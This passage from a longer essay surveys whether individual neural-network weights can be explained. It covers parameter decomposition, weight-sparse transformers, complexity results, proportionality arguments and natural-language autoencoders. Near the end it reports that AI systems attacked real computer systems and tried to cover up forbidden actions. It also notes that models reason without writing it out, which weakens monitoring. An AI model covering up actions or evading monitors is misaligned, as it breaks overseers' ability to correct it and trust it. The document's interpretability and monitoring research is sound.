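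To measure side effects, the researchers compared the edited model's predictions with the original's, both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and on text in general. They did the same for LoRA updates trained to produce the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible:

| Trained update | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Larger than the hand edit's |
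| LoRA, 947 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

With enough examples, ordinary training still had fewer side effects than the hand edit. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls the hand edit's side effects similarly low, though it mentions the remaining gap. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked the task because it looked easy, and that the hand edit used the first method they tried. Some of its side effects may come from the layer between the edit and the model's output, which also takes the component's output as input.

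The edit is still a better test of explanation than most of the edits in the previous section. The researchers used a description of the component to choose what to change and to predict the result. They were right about the main effect but did not predict the size of the side effects.

### Tying components to activations

The VPD team wrote in the online post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the approach was more or less ready for models people care about. A test on larger models came in September 2026. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) addresses the problem that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions by pairing each component with a feature in the network's activations. A single set of numbers, few of which are active at a time, must both reconstruct the activations and determine which components are switched on. A component can then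 be described by the feature it is paired with.

Their method also checks components against the output of the matrix they belong to, instead of the model's final output many layers later. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models and ran an intruder test, in which guessing gets 20 percent:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
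| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD's components were no more coherent than chance in the two larger models. Its developers had not trained it this way, on a single matrix deep inside a model with 8 billion weights, and competitors chose the settings, so it might do better with more tuning. Still, the result suggests that VPD's success on four layers may not extend to larger models.

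Cao and colleagues also deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random components, but with VPD it was no more concentrated than chance. In absolute terms, the edits were not very precise, since the chosen feature changed only about 5 percent as much as the other features did.

The new method drops VPD's losses on the components' sum and on independent removal, because adding them gave mixed or worse results. Its components reproduce what a matrix does on ordinary text, but they are not trained to add up to the matrix. This makes the method closer to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show is a special case of their formulation. A component that explains the matrix's behaviour may therefore tell us little about why any weight in the matrix has its value.

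The Qwen result also covers only one attention matrix. The largest model they decomposed completely was GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components across 72 matrices. In it, they recovered much of a well-known circuit for working out who receives something in sentences about two people. Some components detect a name that has appeared before and pass this to a head that keeps the model from choosing that name again. Deleting one pair of components from that head's weights largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. They only partly understood several other components.

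### Training networks with mostly zero weights

One can train a network so that its single connections are readable, instead of looking for readable parts in a finished network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025), researchers at OpenAI forced most of the weights to be exactly zero throughout training, so each neuron had only a few connections.

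Weight sparsity addresses the problem that one weight serves many functions, as the incoming weight of the "Denver" neuron does. Suppose 6,400 neurons can write to the position of the residual stream that such a weight reads. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, about six of those neurons write to it, and a person can examine all six.

Gao and colleagues tested this on simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For that task, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Researchers can trace this process connection by connection, which is rarely possible in an ordinary model.

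In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The networks they explained were also built to have readable circuits, and work on connecting these networks to existing models was still preliminary.

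Sparsity makes it easier to say what a connection is for, but it doesn't remove the dependence between weights. Even in the two-weight network, which has no spare connections, explaining the value of either weight requires referring to the other.

### Is there one right set of components?

Rerunning VPD yields a similar number of components in use, but the components themselves vary much more. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with five random seeds and matched each component to the most similar one from another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.52 for input patterns and 0.48 for output patterns, compared with 0.13 for untrained components. Ordinary transcoders were more consistent, at 0.81 for the type that replaces one layer and 0.61 for the type that writes to several.

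Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single set of true mechanisms to find. They think many different decompositions may be equally faithful to the network, so they do not conclude that one of the runs must be wrong. They also note that looking for a single true set assumes that such mechanisms exist at all outside toy models.

This matters more for explaining a weight than for editing a model, where it may be enough that the edit works. In the small matrix, the weight of 3 is 2 + 1 if we split it into French and code, and 3 + 0 if we split it by input. The inputs gave us a reason to prefer one split. If two decompositions of a language model need equally few components and work equally well when components are removed, we have no such reason, and the weight has two equally good explanations.

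A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised a different worry. The method looks for components that matter on few tokens, but the computations people most want to understand, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method had found components that are active on almost every token, such as the pair for recent tokens. The researcher conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token.

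### Finished weights and the steps that formed them

These decompositions describe only weights after training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that components could also help to describe weight changes, but they list this as future work. In the small matrix, suppose one training step changes the weights from 3, 1, 4 and −2 to 3.2, 1.2, 4.1 and −1.9. These are hard to interpret as four separate changes, but together they make the French component 10 percent stronger and leave the code component unchanged.

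They also propose decomposing the whole weight difference from fine-tuning, and Cao and colleagues have a similar idea for finding which mechanisms fine-tuning changed. Neither group has reported results.

The French component comes from decomposing the finished weights, and it may not have existed early in training. Describing a whole run would require decomposing many snapshots and matching the components across them. Since two decompositions of identical weights match only moderately well, it would be hard to tell whether a component had changed during training or the method had split the weights differently. Reliable matching would solve that problem, but it would still only describe what each step changed. How much a stronger French component lowered the loss would depend on how the other components changed in the same step.

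## Is explaining single weights impossible, too costly, or aimed at the wrong level?

Even a method that reliably matched components across snapshots would describe changes in components, not in single weights. Three arguments suggest that researchers won't get further than this or shouldn't try, and each leads to different advice. If single weights have no explanation that a person could grasp, better tools won't help. If an explanation exists but takes too long to find, faster methods or a more modest question might help. If a single weight is the wrong thing to explain, researchers should study larger units instead.

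### A world too complicated to summarise

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from a contrast. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students can follow every line. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at them. Their argument has three steps:

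1. Understanding a system requires a description compact enough for a person to grasp.
2. Most of what a capable network stores comes from the world, and much of the world consists of particulars that no rule summarises.
3. A compact description of the weights would therefore leave out much of what makes the network work.

They conclude that people understand a network's architecture, loss and learning rule, which are all compact, far better than its trained weights.

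Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has around 10^1600 reasonably likely games, and nobody knows a short set of rules for playing it well. Whichever few rules a Go player has learned, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

But a game that can unfold in a huge number of ways may still have a short rule for perfect play. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and one short calculation gives perfect play however large the heaps are. The evidence that Go has no such rule is that people have long failed to find one.

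Their example of balloons is more convincing. People know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. None of these facts follows from the others. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 object categories. They also report that engineers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the compressed networks were no easier to read.

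The requirement that an explanation be compact is easier to question. Nobody can reduce an encyclopaedia to a page without losing most of it, but a reader can understand any article and look up the rest. A network might likewise be long but readable. Cammarata holds roughly this view and reports that most neurons are readable even in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. Compactness isn't enough for understanding either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

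The comparison with an encyclopaedia works for neurons or components but not for single weights, because a weight contributes to thousands of entries at once, while an article has its own page.

Knowing the learning rule doesn't help much with a single weight either. The same rule applies to every weight, so it can't explain by itself why one rose and its neighbour fell. That depends on the starting weights and the training data, and the data are very large. The Pythia model with 410 million weights was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At two bytes per token, that is about 600 gigabytes, while the weights take up 1.6 gigabytes. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in full. In their view, we understand how the network came about without understanding every detail of what it learned.

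Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure predict its behaviour well. Lillicrap and Kording object to treating brains the same way, because the atoms in a gas are alike, interchangeable and quick to lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and its memory may go back to birth.

Trained networks are somewhere in between. The neurons of a layer are interchangeable before training, but afterwards a "war" neuron can't replace a "church" neuron. The gas comparison works best for very wide networks, in which each weight barely changes and only the total effect matters. Ordinary language models also follow some laws of this kind, such as the relationship between weight decay and the peak size of the largest activations. But such a law doesn't describe any single weight, just as the temperature of a gas doesn't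 describe any single atom.

Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to have proved that trained networks are beyond understanding, but they suggest looking for a proof. In their view, success would mean having a language for describing trained networks that is good enough for people to write a powerful image recogniser directly as code, without training it. Editing emoticons by hand is a very small step in that direction.

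### What the complexity theorems prove

Suppose that every weight does have an explanation a person could follow. Finding it could still take too long:

1. To explain a weight, one has to find the parts it works with and the parts that could replace it, which means finding the smallest circuits or minimal causes that contain it.
2. No method can find these quickly in every network.
3. The networks people want to explain are among the hard cases.

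Most of the evidence for the second step comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of ordinary layers of neurons, and treated a circuit as a subset of the neurons. Among other things, they asked whether a given network contains a circuit of at most a certain size that by itself produces the network's output for a given input.

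They proved that many versions of this question are NP-hard. A method that always answered such a question quickly would also quickly solve a large class of famous problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Trying every subset is impractical because a network of just 100 neurons has about 10^30 of them, and testing a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

Removing neurons one at a time is an unreliable shortcut. Suppose two neurons contribute 5 and −5 to a sum. Removing either one changes the sum, so both seem necessary, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

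Adolfi and colleagues also found that the difficulty remains in shallow networks. Many of the questions stay hard even if one accepts a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest, or a method that occasionally gives a wrong answer or takes too long. Some questions belong to a still harder class, in which even checking a proposed answer seems to take too long.

Less ambitious questions can be easy. One is to find a working circuit, which may contain superfluous neurons, and one neuron whose removal breaks it. If we remove neurons one at a time, in any order, some removal must break a working circuit, because the full network works and the empty one does not. Binary search can find such a neuron among a million with about 20 tests.

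However, this answer may depend on the order in which the weights are removed. In the earlier "yes" network, where either weight was enough, the breaking point is whichever of a and b is removed second.

Checking for an actual cause in Halpern and Pearl's original sense is NP-complete too, as described earlier.

These theorems may not apply to the networks people care about. They cover all networks, including ones built so that finding the circuit means solving a hard puzzle, and gradient descent might never produce such a network. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve large cases of an NP-complete problem because the cases they meet in practice have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some of their harder questions translate into NP-complete ones, for which better methods exist.

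They defend studying the worst case by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume anything helpful. They add that existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits in experiments, which they take to suggest that real problems are at least this hard. But those failures could also come from crude methods. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for circuits with provable guarantees, most current search methods are still heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually work.

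Not every question about a weight requires a search. To see what happens when we overwrite one weight, we only need to run the network again. Other questions take a lot of computation, but adding processors shortens the time proportionally. The table that traces every weight of a small image classifier to every training image would take 285 years to fill row by row on one processor, but only about ten days on 10,000 processors. If the work instead doubles with each additional neuron, 10,000 processors can handle only 13 more neurons than one processor can in the same time.

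Finding a set of weights that works with a given weight may therefore take little computation, but proving that the set is the smallest, or that no other weights could take over if the set were removed, may be infeasible.

### Causes of the right size

Some explanations are too detailed. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because the triangle was red" explains the peck better than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo's principle of proportionality requires a cause to include what makes a difference to the effect and leave out the rest. James Woodward, another philosopher, stated a similar requirement in terms of intervention, in which different states of the cause should match different states of the effect.

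Applied to weights, this gives an argument about level:

1. A good explanation cites a cause that is as specific as its effect requires, and no more.
2. The effects people care about, such as an answer or an ability, rarely depend on the exact value of one weight.
3. A single weight is therefore usually too fine a unit, and a larger one would explain more.

In the two-weight network, with w1 at 1.2 and w2 at 2.1, the output is 2.52 times the input. Explaining this by saying that w1 is 1.2 is too specific, because a w1 of 2.4 would give the same output if w2 were 1.05. It is also incomplete, because a w1 of 1.2 gives a different output with any other w2. Saying that the product of the weights is 2.52 avoids both problems, because the output depends on the weights only through their product.

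But the right level depends on the effect being explained. The settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have the same product, yet one training step on the same example led to different outputs. Explaining that difference requires both weights, because the product was the same in each case. Proportionality therefore favours larger units less clearly for explaining how a network learns than for explaining what it does.

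The triangle's being scarlet is still a cause of the pecking, even if it is too specific, because the pigeon would not have pecked if someone had painted the triangle blue. Proportionality is therefore a standard for judging which explanation is better, and which one is better depends on who is asking. An engineer who rounds a model's weights to save memory and finds that it now produces gibberish may want to know exactly which weight was responsible.

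Super weights are a test case for the claim that single weights rarely matter. Deleting one can ruin a model that can lose thousands of other large weights. "Someone deleted a large weight" is then too vague to explain the damage, and the specific weight is close to a proportionate cause. But restoring the activation that the weight normally produces repairs part of the damage, and for that part the missing activation is a more proportionate cause than the missing weight. Proportionality therefore does not rule out single-weight explanations, but we have to find the exceptions by experiment.

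The argument also leaves open which larger unit to use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. The multiplications with the weights belong to the implementation, and people already know essentially everything about that level. On this view, the arithmetic already explains a single weight, and the open questions are at the levels above.

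AI Frontiers' sceptical essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends starting at an even higher level. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The essay favours representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and changes those patterns to control a model. It argues that studying single parts reveals little, because models often keep much of their behaviour after whole layers are removed.

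Removing a layer can also show only that another part has taken over, and a higher-level analysis can miss this. For example, when dangerous knowledge is removed from a model, the model's answers alone may not show whether the knowledge was deleted or only hidden. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that most of the removal methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge, and that neurons helped to show how.

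In that work, however, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though generally better than a keyword search. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### A reader with a perfect memory

We can separate the three arguments by imagining a reader who remembers the full log of a training run, which takes up hundreds of terabytes even for a small language model. This reader could easily keep track of a million particulars and would not need a compact description. The argument from incompressibility therefore depends on the limits of human readers.

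Memory does not replace experiments, however. To know how one training example affected a weight's final value, our reader would need to compare that value with the one from a run without the example. The log doesn't contain that run, so the reader would have to work it out. To answer questions about minimal circuits, the reader would have to search through combinations.

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proved that a similar search stays intractable even without many other obstacles to understanding a circuit. But it studied abstract biological networks, and Adolfi and colleagues later wrote that its results were too abstract to inform circuit discovery in artificial networks.

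Suppose the reader also has unlimited computing power, and can rerun training with any change and test every combination of weights. In the two-weight network where both weights rose from 0.2 to 1, the contribution of w1 ranged from 0.34 to practically nothing, depending on what we undo or freeze and how long we train. The reader would know all of these numbers and what each one measures. But no further calculation would show which is the "real" contribution, because someone still has to choose what to hold fixed.

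Nor does unlimited computing make a fragile connection, such as one to the last digit of an unrelated starting weight, any more robust.

The reader also needs to know about the world. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a forum post, makes this point with a diagram in which rain or a sprinkler can make a pavement wet. The words "rain" and "sprinkler" make the diagram look easy to understand, but replacing them with random strings would not change the mathematics. On this view, interpreting a model means working out what its internal parts correspond to in the world, which exact access to the numbers does not reveal.

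One reply to the post objects that size also matters, because five unlabelled quantities are much easier to interpret than 5,000, though a trillion and a quadrillion are about equally hard. Size would make no difference to the perfect reader, whose only remaining problem would be matching parts to the world.

The reader could predict the network perfectly from single weights and would not need components. But to tell us anything useful about a run, the reader would still have to choose a level of description. A person can use the statement "The French component grew by 10 percent", but not the four weight changes behind it.

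### Could an AI system be that reader?

Lillicrap and Kording suggested that some future AI might understand networks that people never can. Today's AI systems are far from the imagined reader, since they make mistakes and can't take in hundreds of terabytes at once. But they can write programs to search a log, and many of them can work in parallel. They already experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them.

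*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that trains an AI to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. The method needs no examples of correct explanations, because an explanation can be checked by how well the original activation can be reconstructed from it. If "the model is planning a rhyme" is a good description of an activation, it should help to recover the activation's numbers.

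But text can reconstruct activations well without being true. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by starting the training from implausible guesses about what the model's activations represented. The resulting system reconstructed the activations nearly as well as one that started from plausible guesses, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. The text apparently encoded the information in a way that didn't depend on its literal meaning. Other changes, such as including irrelevant statements among the guesses, affected the method less.

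These systems read activations. Reading weight changes is harder, as the Reader's poor results in the fine-tuning experiments showed. Even a perfect AI reader might not help people understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares a model that gives only predictions to an oracle, which we can trust only because of its record. The same would be true of an AI that always predicted correctly what would happen if we changed a weight, but gave reasons nobody could follow. Its predictions might be enough for an engineer, but they wouldn't help someone who wanted to understand why the weight changed.

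### Optimism and scepticism about full explanation

Whether an AI reader could pass its understanding on to people depends partly on what it found. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise (handle new cases correctly). They argue that mechanistic interpretability could not succeed if the conjecture were false.

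They reason that regular behaviour can be described briefly. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. A network that handles new cases must have found patterns in its training data, whereas one trained on random data can only memorise. So the part of a network that generalises should have a shorter description than a list of all its answers.

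This only partly answers Lillicrap and Kording. A description can be much shorter than such a list and still be too long for a person to understand, or use concepts that people don't have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that models may have memorised some answers and may rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Their optimism doesn't extend to single weights. They expect the important variables to be features, which researchers have to discover and which are generally neither neurons nor weights.

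According to an AI Frontiers essay, people probably won't get even that far. An advanced model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could explain the model, the essay argues, engineers could probably build a far smaller one. A summary could capture the main patterns but would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

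The demand for a one-paragraph description is stricter than necessary. A mechanic can explain why a car won't start without describing the whole car in a paragraph. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a short explanation of one failure may not help anyone anticipate the next.

The essay also bases its argument on the field's record up to May 2025. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another dataset. A study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, took months to find neurons involved in one task, and these worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

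AI agents have since made the slow part of such studies much faster. The newer work on neurons makes the essay's conclusion that there are almost no returns look too harsh, but it doesn't refute the doubts the essay raises about a complete explanation. Cammarata's essay led some people at OpenAI to hope that mechanistic interpretability was nearly solved, but *I Can See Everything* concludes that it doesn't show this.

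### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking models into readable components and describing how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now gives priority to work that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at several levels of abstraction.

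Most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern present needs:

- Safety staff need to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect future models.
- A model's written reasoning may become less revealing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
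- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment.

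A change of priorities is weak evidence that a full explanation is impossible, because a team facing urgent problems might postpone one even if it expected to succeed eventually. But Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. That judgement about difficulty comes from people who had good reason to want the larger project to work, and they responded by looking for explanations at other levels. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
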